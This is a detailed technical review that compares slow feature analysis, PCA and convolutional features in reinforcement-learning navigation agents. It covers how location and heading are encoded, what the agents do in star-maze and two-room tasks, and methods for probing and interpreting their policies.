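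The encoder was a small vision transformer rather than a convolutional network. It divides each 224 × 224 image into 256 patches and relates them to one another. The viewpoint also differs from that of Lange and colleagues' agent. Each image shows both rooms, the wall between them, the door and the agent, which appears as a red mark. If the mark has a constant size and nothing else is red, the average column of the red pixels gives the agent's x coordinate, and the average row gives y. Both are weighted sums of pixels, so a linear probe on the raw image might do almost as well as one on the learned features.

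A first-person image doesn't show the agent, so a model has to infer the agent's position from how the surroundings look. The agent in the two-room task is also a point without a heading. The high scores therefore don't indicate how well a predictive world model would encode pose from a first-person camera. Testing that would require training the model on first-person images and probing it for both location and heading.

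## Which extractor gave the clearest features in direct comparison?

Lange and colleagues compared all three kinds of extractor on the same first-person images. Hierarchical slow features gave the clearest maps of location, while the maps for PCA and NatureCNN showed only a few noisy patterns. PCA encoded heading about as well as the slow features did. The heading probe failed on NatureCNN, but it used only part of that network's output.

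### Environments and images

The comparison covers three layouts. The star-shaped maze has a central room with several arms, which look alike except for the angles at which their walls cut across the checkerboard floor. WallGap has two joined rooms that look identical apart from the distant skyscraper. In FourColoredRooms, no two walls look the same.

Lange and colleagues removed the red target before they collected the random-walk images, because it would have blocked some positions. During the walk, the simulator moved the agent to a new starting point whenever it reached the episode's step limit (250 steps in FourColoredRooms). These restarts spread the visits evenly, but SFA treats each sudden jump as a fast change.

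They found that the jumps had no noticeable effect if episodes were long enough, and a rough calculation shows why. A jump to an unrelated pose produces an average squared change of 2 in a feature with unit variance. 320 jumps in 80,000 steps therefore raise the Δ-value of every pose feature by about 0.008, which hardly affects the order of the features.

hSFA and PCA each reduced an image to 32 features, which in the case of PCA explained 82% to 92% of the pixel variance. For NatureCNN, Lange and colleagues took the best of five agents in each environment and ordered its 512 features with PCA. They then examined all three extractors on another 80,000 images per layout:

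| | hSFA | PCA | NatureCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 80,000 from a random walk, without the target | the same 80,000 | 1 or 2 million from the agent's own attempts at the task |
| Location maps | first 6 of 32 features | first 6 of 32 features | first 6 principal components of 512 features |
| Input to the heading probe | all 32 features | all 32 features | first 32 principal components |
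| Location on the maps | clear | a few noisy patterns | a few noisy patterns |
| Heading from the probe | within a few degrees | similar | close to noise |

### Location

In FourColoredRooms, the slowest feature is nearly constant within each of the four rooms but differs between them, so a person can tell which room the agent is in from that feature alone. In the star-shaped maze, the fifth feature is strongly positive only in the central room. Early features tend to show the agent's position in the overall layout, and later ones add local detail.

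The slow features also distinguish the arms of the star-shaped maze, although the only cue is the angle between the walls and the floor pattern. This cue probably accounts for little of the variance between images, so PCA would tend to discard it, whereas SFA rescales all directions to the same variance before selecting the slowest ones.

PCA and NatureCNN features also contain some information about location, but Lange and colleagues saw a meaningful pattern in only a few dimensions, and these maps were considerably noisier than those of hSFA. Part of the noise in the PCA maps is probably heading, since a probe can recover heading from PCA features. The PCA features would then be informative but not clean, because a single value would depend on both the agent's location and its heading.

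### Two rooms that look the same

The slow features can't tell the two rooms of WallGap apart, and neither could any other extractor that receives one image at a time. A score for location would have to allow for this.

Suppose the lower room is an exact copy of the upper one, shifted by the room's length L, and no view distinguishes them. If the agent visits both evenly, its coordinate y along the line through the two rooms has a variance of L²/3. Perfect features would reveal its position within a room, but leave two candidate points a distance L apart. The best guess lies halfway between them and is always wrong by L/2, so

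R² = 1 − (L²/4) / (L²/3) = 0.25

An R² of 0.25 for y would therefore be the best possible result in this version of WallGap and a poor one in FourColoredRooms.

The symmetry interfered less with the encoding of heading. The fourth slow feature in WallGap is negative when the agent faces south-west, positive when it faces north-east, and changes gradually in between. The skyscraper may have helped, because a distant landmark lies in nearly the same direction from both rooms.

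### Heading

For each extractor, Lange and colleagues split the map of one WallGap feature into six heading sectors. The second PCA feature shows the same kind of dependence on heading as the fourth slow feature, though less clearly. The fourth principal component of NatureCNN remains noisy in every sector.

Linear probes recovered the angle from the slow features to within a few degrees. PCA gave similar results, while the estimates from NatureCNN were effectively noise.

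PCA's success means that features don't have to be slow for heading to be readable from them in these environments. This fits the earlier observation that turning shifts the image in a regular way, which weighted sums of pixels can capture. PCA may encode heading in fewer features than hSFA, whose first features mostly contain location, but Lange and colleagues did not measure how the error falls with more features, so this remains open. They also published the results as scatter plots without an average error, so a modest difference between the two methods could be hard to see.

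### Why the location result needs a score

The comparison for location depends entirely on a person's judgment of the maps. The researchers plotted the agent's position at every step, so they could have scored each extractor with two more linear regressions, for x and y.

The choice of maps also favours hSFA. Location tends to come first among its features, so the published maps are likely to show it. PCA orders its features by variance, so clearer location patterns could be among the 26 features per layout that the maps leave out. A linear probe on all 32 features would show whether PCA lacks the location information or just spreads it over many features.

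NatureCNN has the same disadvantage. Applying linear SFA instead of PCA to its 512 features would put any slow information in the first components and make the comparison with hSFA more direct, although SFA could only recombine features the network already computes.

### Why the NatureCNN heading probe may have failed

The heading probe received only the 32 highest-variance principal components of NatureCNN's 512 features, so it could miss heading information present in the full set. For example, suppose 32 features vary independently with a variance of 4, two others follow the sine and cosine of the heading with a variance of 1, and the rest are constant. The first 32 principal components then contain no information about heading, so the probe fails completely, although a probe on all 512 features would recover the heading exactly.

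Now suppose the two heading features are three times as large and the policy's weights for them are a third as large. The agent behaves exactly as before, but the heading features have a variance of 9 and become the first two principal components. The same probe now succeeds. Two networks with identical behaviour can thus give opposite results in this test, because PCA depends on the scale of the features, which the reward does not determine.

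The 40,000 training images would have been enough to train a probe on all 512 features, with about 78 images per feature. Lange and colleagues also don't report results for an untrained copy of the network as a baseline.

The result also comes from only one agent per environment, which Lange and colleagues selected for its task performance. A network's features depend on its random starting weights, so the other four agents in each environment may have encoded heading differently. The probes show that heading was not linearly readable from the leading components of these particular networks.

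### Different training images

hSFA and PCA learned from a random walk, but NatureCNN learned from the images that its own agent encountered. An agent that has learned to walk straight to the target may seldom see some parts of the maze, or may cross them in only one direction, so that location and heading vary together.

*Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (2025) identifies a gap in understanding between slow features from random walks and those from directed behaviour, which is common late in training. It studies the directed case using Markov chains, simple models in which the next state depends only on the current one.

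The paper was partly a response to disappointing results from Hakenes and Glasmachers in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Feature Extraction*. They trained a convolutional network to estimate future reward in the video game ViZDoom, and added slowness as a second objective. A separate branch turned the output of the convolutional layers into 16 slow features. The agent didn't use these features, but learning them changed the filters it used.

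The slowness loss fell substantially, so the network learned slow features. However, the agents collected less reward than the baseline in both environments where they had to gather health packs. Hakenes and Glasmachers also found that filters trained on reward alone barely changed from their random starting values. Training with the slowness loss produced visible structure in the filters of both convolutional layers, but the purpose of that structure was not obvious.

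They did not test whether the features encoded location or heading, so their results don't show which training signal makes pose easier to read from the features. They also note that their network was much shallower than those in earlier work on gradient-based SFA. A fair comparison would train hSFA and a convolutional network on the same images, once from a random walk and once from a goal-directed agent.

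### Three versions of the conclusion

Lange and colleagues report in their results section that PCA and NatureCNN resolve some location information, and that PCA encodes heading about as well as hSFA. But in the discussion, they write that PCA and convolutional features "do not or barely encode information about location and heading", which contradicts their heading probe for PCA.

*Beyond Trial and Error in Reinforcement Learning* (Lange, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2024) gives a third summary of the same experiments, in which SFA extracts both location and heading, PCA extracts only heading, and convolutional networks encode neither. This corrects the statement about PCA and heading, but it reduces the limited location information in PCA and NatureCNN to none. The summary adds no new test of the features. Its statement about convolutional networks is also broader than the published maps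 and probes, which cover NatureCNN but not CustomCNN, the study's second convolutional network.

An agent's poor performance in the star-shaped maze can't show that its extractor has discarded the pose, although such performance is part of the discussion's evidence for what the features contain. The PCA agent did badly in that maze even though heading was easy to recover from PCA features.

### A comparison with views from above

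*Reinforcement Learning on Slow Features of High-Dimensional Input Streams* (Legenstein, Wilbert and Wiskott, 2010) had already compared SFA and PCA on simpler images. The agent was a fish, seen from above, that had to swim to either a disc or a cross, depending on which of two types of fish it was. A four-layer hSFA network compressed each 155 × 155 pixel image, and a small control network then chose the fish's speed and direction.

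In one experiment, PCA replaced the SFA steps in the hierarchy, and the control network could hardly learn the task. The layout of the hierarchy stayed the same, so this tests the two criteria more directly than a comparison between hSFA and ordinary PCA. However, the experiment measured performance, not whether a person could read the features.

In another experiment, Legenstein and colleagues averaged blocks of 2 × 2 pixels and applied linear PCA to the whole image. A linear regression on the result could identify the type of fish, but not the positions of the fish or the objects. They cite earlier work in which a regression could often extract such quantities from hierarchical slow features.

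This supports the finding that PCA is worse than hSFA for location, using a numerical method instead of visual judgement. But hSFA also had several nonlinear steps that linear PCA lacked, which may account for part of the difference. For example, a linear feature that responds to brightness on the left responds to the fish, the disc and the cross alike, so its value doesn't identify which one is there. Legenstein and colleagues leave open whether PCA had discarded the positions or encoded them in too complicated a form.

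### PCA and SFA applied to one trained network

*High-level Features for Resource Economy and Fast Learning in Skill Transfer* (Ahmetoglu, Ugur and colleagues, 2021) compared PCA and SFA on the internal activity of the same network. This removes differences in training data and architecture, but it doesn't show how either method would perform on raw images.

The network controlled a simulated robot arm whose tip had to reach a marker on an 80 × 100 cm table without getting close to a rectangular obstacle. It received images from a camera above the table and learned from reward which of nine actions to choose. Ahmetoglu and colleagues froze the trained network, let it control the arm for 100 episodes, and recorded the activations of the 512 units in its last hidden layer. From these, they computed 100 PCA features and 100 slow features, each a linear combination of the 512 activations.

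They looked for the single unit or feature that correlated most strongly with each of several quantities. The strongest correlations included the following:

| Quantity | Original units | PCA features | Slow features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of joint 1 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Angle of joint 3 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Angle of joint 5 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Distance from tip to goal | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
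| Distance from tip to obstacle | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Whether the path is blocked | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The slowest feature had a correlation of 0.77 with joint 1, so it explains 59% of the variance in that joint's angle. Slow features did best for five of the six joints, but these five results are not all independent, since joints 1 and 6 have identical correlations in all three columns. This is probably because the arm moves in a plane and the two joints turn together. For the distance to the goal, the best original unit did better than any PCA or slow feature, but it explains only about 12% of the variance.

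Ahmetoglu and colleagues also mapped how each feature responds to the position of the arm's tip. The first slow feature follows the tip along one side of the table, and the third follows it along the other. Later slow features respond to scattered regions. The first few PCA features respond to similarly compact regions.

Most maps for the goal's position relative to the tip are scattered under both methods. Ahmetoglu and colleagues conclude that both methods leave this position spread over many features, as it was in the original units. Some features, however, respond recognisably to the obstacle, becoming inactive when the tip is close to it.

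These maps are easier to read than those of Lange and colleagues partly because each point shows a feature's average response over all positions of the goal and the obstacle. A feature that changes greatly with the obstacle can still have a smooth map of tip position, because the averaging hides that variation. Lange and colleagues plotted individual visits instead, so the influence of heading remains visible as noise.

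In a second task with an L-shaped obstacle, Ahmetoglu and colleagues gave a new network either the 100 slow features or all 512 original activations as extra inputs. After training on 100 or 200 arrangements of the table, the networks with slow features got significantly closer to the goal in new arrangements. PCA features also helped, but less than slow features. Both sets contain only linear combinations of the original units, so the advantage must come from how the features organize or select the information.

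The robot-arm study also shows that a convolutional network can encode location after learning from reward. Its task made this more likely than Lange and colleagues' tasks did, because the camera showed the arm directly and the reward at most steps depended on how much closer the tip had moved to the goal.

### Follow-up work since 2024

Lange and colleagues published their code, but no one appears to have independently replicated their comparison. Their project page at Ruhr University Bochum lists only one publication, the 2024 workshop paper.

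The closest later work is Höner's thesis, *On Feature Space Reduction and State Space Discretization*, also from Bochum. Höner compared SFA with convolutional networks in a three-dimensional environment built with the game engine Unity. The agents received first-person images and learned with PPO when their actions were continuous, and with deep Q-networks when they had a fixed set of actions. The two methods of feature extraction performed similarly.

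Höner also built a version of the SFA agent that receives the coordinates of a destination and uses its slow features to navigate there. To do this from different starting points, the agent needs some information about its own location, so this is indirect evidence that the slow features contain it. Höner's main comparison with convolutional networks measures task performance, not how easily a person could read location or heading from either kind of feature.

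## Do clearer features make an agent better or easier to explain?

Clear features help an agent when its task depends on its pose, but can hinder it when the task depends on noticing something that comes into view. Lange and colleagues found both effects in agents that used hierarchical slow features (hSFA). These agents were by far the fastest in a star-shaped maze with a fixed target, but did no better than random movement in the four coloured rooms.

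### Results in four tasks

For each task and extractor, Lange and colleagues trained five agents from different random seeds. The table shows the average number of steps per episode at the end of training, with the lowest and highest of the five agents in brackets. An episode ends at the step limit if the agent has not reached the red box by then.

| Task | hSFA | NatureCNN | CustomCNN | PCA | Random actions | Optimal | Step limit |
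|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star maze, fixed target | 69 (52–82) | 415 (270–592) | 652 (288–1,487) | 773 (621–1,069) | 1,134 (53–1,500) | 36 | 1,500 |
| Star maze, random target | 147 (92–227) | 309 (226–430) | 364 (194–443) | 1,005 (911–1,099) | 1,073 (1–1,500) | 16 | 1,500 |
| WallGap | 277 (184–300) | 266 (233–300) | 300 (299–300) | 179 (168–191) | 300 (300–300) | 76 | 300 |
| FourColoredRooms | 232 (225–239) | 187 (178–201) | 237 (211–250) | 222 (212–233) | 231 (9–250) | 53 | 250 |

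The random-action column covers 100 agents. The optimal values are averages of ten trials in which the researchers steered the agent themselves, using a top-down view of both the agent and the box.

With a fixed target in the star maze, even the slowest hSFA agent took less than a third as many steps as the fastest NatureCNN agent. With a random target, the two ranges barely overlap. In FourColoredRooms, the slowest NatureCNN agent was faster than the fastest agent of every other kind. But five agents are too few to read much into a difference like 277 against 266 steps in WallGap, where at least one agent of each kind never reached the box.

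Average episode length depends on both how often an agent succeeds and how quickly. Lange and colleagues don't report success rates, but if successful episodes in FourColoredRooms took 100 steps, NatureCNN's average of 187 would mean that it found the box 42% of the time, and hSFA's 232 would mean 12%.

### What the agents did

Lange and colleagues also watched the best of the five agents for every extractor except CustomCNN. In the star maze with a fixed target, the hSFA agent immediately turned towards the correct arm, even when the box was out of view, and then walked straight to it. The policy has no memory, so it must have chosen the direction of its first turn from the view of the room alone. The agent sometimes got stuck at a protruding corner. The NatureCNN agent walked in circles until it saw the box, and the PCA agent wandered in a random direction until it hit a wall.

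The PCA agent's failure is surprising because a linear probe can recover heading from its features, and its policy has the same layers as the hSFA agent's. Its features may not encode location clearly enough for it to aim at the arm from different starting points. Ordinary PCA features also differ widely in scale, while slow features all have a variance of 1. A policy may learn more easily from evenly scaled inputs, whatever they encode, so a fair test would rescale the PCA features.

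When the target's position was random, the hSFA agent circled the central room until it saw the box and then walked straight to it. The agent couldn't work out which arm to choose from its pose, but knowing its pose may have helped it keep to a useful route. The NatureCNN agent turned on the spot instead, so it never found the box if it started somewhere with no view of the box.

In WallGap, the hSFA agent often walked in the wrong direction. Its features have the same values in both rooms, but the agent should head for the gap in the upper room and look for the box in the lower room. The PCA agent wandered until it saw the gap, walked to it, and then wandered until it saw the box. This strategy depends on what is in view, not on the agent's position.

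In FourColoredRooms, the hSFA agent covered most of the room it started in but did not search the others, and it did not react to the box when it came into view. The NatureCNN agent covered less ground but walked straight to a visible box. The PCA agent also tended to approach gaps and the box, though less directly, and often ran out of time.

The box was missing from the training images, but that can't fully explain why the hSFA agent ignored it. Lange and colleagues trained PCA on the same images, and the PCA agent reacted to the box, as did the hSFA agents in the star maze. Wall colours may have contributed, because the slow features in FourColoredRooms must respond to colour to distinguish the rooms, and the box adds another patch of colour. Earlier work used hSFA to extract the positions of slowly moving objects that appeared in the training images, so adding the box to the training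 images might help. Lange and colleagues also suggest combining hSFA with a second extractor for understanding the scene.

### What CustomCNN isolates

CustomCNN matches hSFA in the size and spacing of its first-layer patches, but learns from reward. It needed more steps than hSFA in all four tasks, though only five more in FourColoredRooms. This shows that processing the image in similar patches isn't enough to produce the hSFA agents' success in the star mazes.

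However, CustomCNN and hSFA differ in more than their training signal. If CustomCNN uses no padding, its last layer outputs 32 values at each of 35 positions, or 1,120 in total, while hSFA outputs 32. CustomCNN also lacks hSFA's quadratic expansion, and its weights keep changing while the policy learns. To isolate the value of slowness, one could give agents the same hSFA architecture with weights frozen at random values, or frozen after training to reconstruct the image.

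The extractors also differ in how much data and computing time they need. Before the agent starts learning the task, hSFA needs 80,000 images, equivalent to 8% of the training steps in the star maze with a fixed target. Lange and colleagues report that training then runs about half as fast as with a convolutional network. Höner nevertheless lists computational efficiency as a potential advantage of SFA, along with better generalisation to different target positions.

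### Slow features compared with the true state

Lange and colleagues did not compare their agents with one trained on the true pose, a comparison that would have shown how much the extractor limits performance. Legenstein and colleagues made this comparison in their fish-tank task, in which a fish had to swim to a disc or a cross depending on its type. They trained the same small control network once on the 32 slowest features and once on the fish's position, orientation and type, and the positions of both objects. Both versions learned at a similar rate and reached similar performance.

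In a harder version, the fish no longer bounced off the walls, and learning took about twice as long. In this version, the network learned faster from slow features than from the true state. Slow features can't contain more information than the true state, but they may make it easier to use. For example, they can include waves and products of the coordinates that the control network would otherwise have to compute.

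The number of features also mattered. With 16 slow features, the network learned much more slowly and collected less reward. With 28, it did nearly as well as with 32. Using 64 didn't change the average reward, but the fish occasionally set off in the wrong direction.

These results come from a dense reward, which signalled at every step whether the fish had moved closer to its target. Legenstein and colleagues also tested a sparse reward in a task modelled on the Morris water maze, where a rat must find a hidden platform. The fish received a reward for reaching a fixed, invisible target and a penalty for hitting a wall. With 16 slow features, it learned a near-optimal route in about 40 episodes. However, the fish always faced the same way in the images, so the extractor only had to encode its location.

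PCA features nearly failed in the task with two types of fish, even though the network received 64 of them. In the earlier comparison of features, a linear regression on whole-image PCA features could recover only the fish's type. PCA encoded heading well in the first-person mazes, but turning changes the image differently in that view.

In a top-down view, the fish is a small image that rotates against a fixed background. If the fish visits all positions equally often at every heading, and we ignore the edges of the tank, then the average of any weighted sum of pixels at a given heading depends only on the average weight and the fish's total brightness. Neither changes when the fish turns, so no weighted sum of pixels can correlate with its heading. In a first-person view, turning shifts the whole scene across the image, so a weighted sum can track the heading.

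A first-person view can also make a task easier to solve without knowing the pose. Legenstein and colleagues point out that, with such a view, their fish could reach the target by keeping it in the centre of view.

### Slowness as an extra training objective

Hakenes and Glasmachers tested whether slowness improves a convolutional network when it serves as a second training objective beside reward. They used five environments from the video game ViZDoom, with 15 runs for each method:

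| Environment | What the agent has to do | Effect of the slowness objective |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Move left or right to line up with one enemy | Faster learning |
| Defend the Center | Turn on the spot and shoot approaching enemies | No benefit |
| Health Gathering | Collect health packs in an open room | Less reward |
| Health Gathering Supreme | Collect health packs in a maze and avoid poison | Less reward |
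| My Way Home | Find a green vest in a maze of connected rooms | No real benefit |

My Way Home is the closest of these to Lange and colleagues' tasks, because the agent starts in a random room and has to find its way. The only method that clearly improved on the baseline there combined an autoencoder with filters trained to classify photographs. In Basic, every extra method sped up learning, so the benefit was not specific to slowness.

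The agents never received the slow features themselves, so these results don't contradict hSFA's success in the star mazes. The results show that training filters for slowness doesn't reliably help an agent that uses the filters for something else. The lower reward in the health-pack tasks may have a similar cause to the hSFA agent's failure to detect the box, since a pack can enter or leave view with a single turn.

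### A real robot

In *Robot Navigation using Reinforcement Learning and Slow Feature Analysis*, Böhmer (2012) tested slow features on a wheeled robot with a camera in a rectangular area. He reduced each image to 32 × 16 colour pixels, or 1,536 numbers, and trained a nonlinear form of SFA on about 35,000 images from a random drive. The robot could move forward about 30 cm or turn 45 degrees left or right. It received a reward for entering a goal area and a penalty for coming within 50 cm of a wall.

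With 128 slow features, the robot reached the goal in about 80% of 20 test runs, but often took a long time. In simulation, Böhmer compared slow features with ideal waves computed from the true pose. With 20 to 70 ideal waves, the agent took on average less than one step more than a simple hand-written policy that steered towards the goal. It needed at least 80 slow features, and with those it took two to three extra steps.

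Slow features failed in a simulated environment with two rooms joined by a corridor. Even the agent with ideal waves needed at least 100 of them and took about four unnecessary steps, so the task itself was part of the difficulty. Böhmer also saw the robot hesitate between turning left and right where the two actions had similar estimated values. He attributed this to noise in the features, because agents that used the true pose didn't hesitate.

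Some evidence suggests that people, too, learn more easily from slowly changing features. In *An inductive bias for slowly changing features in human reinforcement learning*, Hedrich, Schulz and colleagues (2024) asked participants to accept or reject coloured shapes for coins. Participants earned more when the relevant feature changed slowly, but the effect was small (about a fifth of a standard deviation), and they did not consistently generalise better to new shapes and colours.

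### A readable input doesn't make the policy readable

Lange and colleagues describe PPO as a black box and don't try to explain its decisions. Their policy uses 6,467 adjustable numbers to turn the 32 slow features into three action scores. A person may be able to tell from the features that the agent is in the western arm facing north, but still not know why it turns left.

Good performance doesn't require a readable pose, either. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) reports that a linear decoder located one navigation agent in an I-shaped maze with 68.5% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for a simpler agent with memory. The study suggests that because the maze is symmetric, the agent can follow a symmetric policy that doesn't depend on its exact position.

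Training an agent to represent its pose can improve its performance, but this is only indirect evidence that the policy uses the pose. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), agents performed better when they also had to predict their heading. They may have used the heading to choose their actions, or the extra task may have improved other features they needed.

### Testing whether the policy uses the pose

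One way to test whether a policy uses heading is to remove it from the features and let the agent act on the rest. Suppose the features z have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, as slow features are. If w contains the weights of the best linear probe for the sine of the heading, then

z′ = z − w (wᵀz) / (wᵀw)

removes everything that a linear probe can use to predict the sine. A second step does the same for the cosine. If the agent gets worse, the researcher should check that removing two random directions does less damage. A nonlinear policy may still recover some heading information from z′, so an unchanged performance doesn't prove that the agent ignores heading.

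Clean features make this test easier to interpret. If one feature encodes the sine alone, the formula sets that feature to zero and leaves the others unchanged, whereas it changes all four mixed features in the earlier example. For NatureCNN, whose features are never negative, replacing a feature with its average is less disruptive than replacing it with zero, because zero may be an unusual value for that feature.

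In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of removing memory units from agents that had to find an object or a given point in simulated rooms. They first trained probes on the 512 units of each agent's memory and identified the units that contributed most to each prediction. Switching off critical individual units changed the agents' behaviour dramatically. However, removing 10% of the units did not affect performance, which suggests that the representation is redundant and other units may contain the same information.

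*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) reports a similar test, which zeroed a few dimensions of an agent's internal state or replaced them with noise. These dimensions were strongly related to direction and obstacles. The agent's performance collapsed, but it still navigated relatively well in a comparison condition. This is evidence that the agent relied on those dimensions, although removing a high-variance dimension might cause a collapse whatever it encodes. The comparison is most convincing if both interventions remove the same amount of variance.

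Removing features can also produce combinations that the policy never met during training. Swapping in the heading part of another pose avoids some of this problem. Let z_A and z_B be the features at the same location with two different headings. If P is the projection onto the directions that the probes use for sine and cosine, then

z′ = z_A + P(z_B − z_A)

has the heading of B according to the probes, and otherwise keeps the features of A. For example, suppose the target arm lies to the east, and the agent walks forward when it faces east and turns right when it faces north. If it faces east and the researcher swaps in the north-facing heading, an agent that uses heading should turn right. Swapping all the features would prove nothing about heading, since a policy without memory would simply act as it does at pose B.

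Researchers could test whether an agent responds to the target in the same way, by rendering the same pose with and without the red box and comparing the action probabilities. If the probabilities don't change for the hSFA agent in FourColoredRooms, a probe for the box would show whether the features fail to encode it or the policy doesn't use it. Lange and colleagues report neither test, so their suspicion that the features were at fault is unconfirmed.

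A researcher can also stop giving outside information to an agent that has memory. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) found that an agent navigating from memory alone often still completed short episodes of up to 5 metres.

Replacing the extractor with the true pose, given as x, y and the sine and cosine of the heading, shows how well an agent can do with a perfect pose and nothing else. In FourColoredRooms, such an agent would get no information about the box, so it would be a useful comparison for the hSFA agent. If the pose-only agent also took about 232 steps, that would suggest that the slow features gave the policy little beyond the pose.

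### Simpler policies

Lange and colleagues suggest that meaningful features may allow a simpler policy, because the policy no longer has to extract information from the image. Böhmer's robot, for example, estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of the slow features and chooses the action with the highest value. With 128 features and three actions, this takes 384 weights. A person can trace how much each feature contributed to a decision, but still needs to know what the features mean.

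A decision tree is another option. It compares one input at a time with a threshold until it reaches an action. Suppose an agent in the centre of the star maze has two features, sin φ and cos φ, where φ is its heading measured anticlockwise from the target arm. A short tree could steer it:

1. If sin φ is above 0.13, turn right.
2. Otherwise, if sin φ is below −0.13, turn left.
3. Otherwise, if cos φ is positive, walk forward. If not, turn left.

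The threshold of 0.13 corresponds to 7.5 degrees, half the angle of one turn. A person can read the whole policy and predict what the agent will do. If the features mixed heading with location, the tree would need many more splits, because it can only approximate a diagonal boundary with a series of steps, each set by a separate threshold.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) adds a hand-made feature, "Pole_Urgency", to a decision tree that balances a pole. The feature gives the tree diagonal boundaries between pole angle and velocity, which lets the researchers draw the policy as a two-dimensional map of safe and emergency zones.

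The tree may copy a trained network or learn directly from reward. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) starts with a copy and removes branches one at a time, checking how each change affects the policy and its performance. It cites human-subject studies that found trees easier to interpret than neural policies. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, instead optimise the whole tree using reward, and their method is competitive with copying a network. If a copied tree agrees with its network on 95% of actions and its errors are independent, it will still deviate at least once in 87% of 40-step episodes.

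Simple policies don't help much if their inputs are meaningless to a person. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes a decision boundary in the video game Ms. Pac-Man with a formula that begins

f(x) = 7.37 + 0.000277 x₂ − 0.000194 x₄ − 0.0083 x₅ − …

Each x is a numbered feature. The formula is easy to calculate, but it doesn't explain what in the game led to a decision.

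*ReShap* (2026) shows the same contrast with trees. In two Atari games, the trees split on 16 numbered features from a convolutional network. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, they split on physical quantities such as position, velocity and angle, so a person can understand each threshold. The printed trees are three-level versions, but the reported scores come from the full trees.

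According to *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), earlier tree-based methods needed hand-made features or structured inputs. Slow features could provide such inputs from camera images without labels, but Lange and colleagues did not train a tree on them. Heading tends to appear in later slow features, and some features repeat or combine location and heading, so a tree trained on slow features would probably be larger than the three-step example. A test of such a tree would need to measure both the agent's reward and how accurately people can predict its next action from the tree and the location maps.

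## When does a noisy feature mislead its reader?

A feature may encode the pose exactly even if its location map looks like noise, while the pattern in a smooth, regular map may come from how a researcher recorded, processed or selected the data.

### Scatter that comes from heading

The extractors that Lange and colleagues compared have no memory, and their weights stay fixed during the test. hSFA adds random noise only during training. If nothing in the room moves except the agent, the extractors therefore produce the same features every time it returns to the same pose. Neighbouring points in a location map then differ in colour because the agent faced different ways or because the feature changes sharply over a short distance, not because of random noise.

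Take the feature f = cos(πx/L) · cos φ in a room of width L = 10. Its values at three locations are:

| Heading φ | x = 2.5 | x = 5 | x = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| 60° | 0.35 | 0 | −0.35 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

At each location, f averages to zero over all headings, so a map that averages the visits to each spot is white everywhere. A map of individual visits shows overlapping red and blue points. If the agent visits all poses equally often, f is uncorrelated with x, sin φ and cos φ, so a linear probe on f recovers neither location nor heading.

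Yet a person who knows the heading can calculate the location:

x = (L/π) arccos(f / cos φ)

Estimating x from f fails at headings of 90° and 270°, where cos φ is zero, and becomes unreliable near them. In the middle of the room, an error of 0.01 in f shifts the estimate of x by 0.03 units at a heading of 0°, but by 0.37 units at 85°.

Maps split by heading show this kind of mixture, because f rises across the room in some sectors and falls in the opposite ones. Fitting a separate linear probe in each sector measures the effect. With six 60° sectors, two of them centred on the x axis, R² for x is 0.98 in those two and 0.77 in the other four, compared with 0 for a single probe over all headings. PCA features are likely to contain such mixtures, since both the amplitude and the phase of a turning wave can depend on the agent's location.

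Six sectors may still be too few to show that a feature depends on heading. The feature cos 6φ completes a full cycle within every 60° sector, so all six maps look speckled even though the feature depends only on heading. Lange and colleagues saw speckled maps for a NatureCNN component and concluded that its noise did not seem to encode heading. The maps alone rule out only a dependence on heading that varies slowly enough to be visible within a sector.

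A more direct check in a simulator is to hold the agent at one spot, turn it in steps of one or two degrees, and plot the feature against its heading. A regular curve means the scatter came from heading. Another useful check is to render the same pose twice. If the two values differ, something other than the pose has changed, such as the position of the red box or the weights of a network that is still training.

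### Heading in the small components

PCA can drop the heading before anyone draws a map, as in the earlier example with NatureCNN's heading probe, even when the explained variance is high. Suppose 512 features have a total variance of 100. The first 32 principal components describe surfaces and colours, each with variance 3, for a total of 96. The next two are the sine and cosine of the heading, each with variance 0.5, and the remaining 478 share a variance of 3.

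| Components kept | Variance explained | R² for sine and cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 96% | 0 |
| 34 | 97% | 1 |

A researcher who keeps 32 components has kept nearly all the variance and none of the heading.

Such an imbalance can arise even when a network has learned both quantities. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to compute several features of their inputs. The networks represented some features more strongly than others, even after learning all of them. The bias depended on how complex a feature was, when the network learned it and how common it was in the training data.

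*Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up, reports that networks tend to learn simpler features first, and that features learned first tend to take up more variance. Training a network on the hard feature beforehand narrowed this gap but did not close it. The amount of variance a feature takes up is therefore a poor guide to whether the network computes it. In the box-seeking task, the amount of red on each side of the image is simple and useful from the start, while heading is harder to extract. A PCA of the network's features could then rank red first and heading far down, even if the network computes both.

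The remedy is to fit a regularised probe to all 512 features and to plot its score against the number of components, up to the full set. If the score jumps late in the curve, the signal was in the low-variance components. Rescaling every feature to unit variance before PCA may also move the signal into earlier components, though it amplifies features that barely vary.

### Waves from smooth data

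PCA can produce wave patterns from data with no underlying oscillation. Shinn (2023) showed this for signals that vary smoothly over time or space, and for signals of limited duration that are shifted relative to one another. Dyer and Kording (2023) warn in a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, that very different data can give similar components. They illustrate this with three sets of points that have the same principal components: a single cloud, several separate clouds and the outline of a dinosaur.

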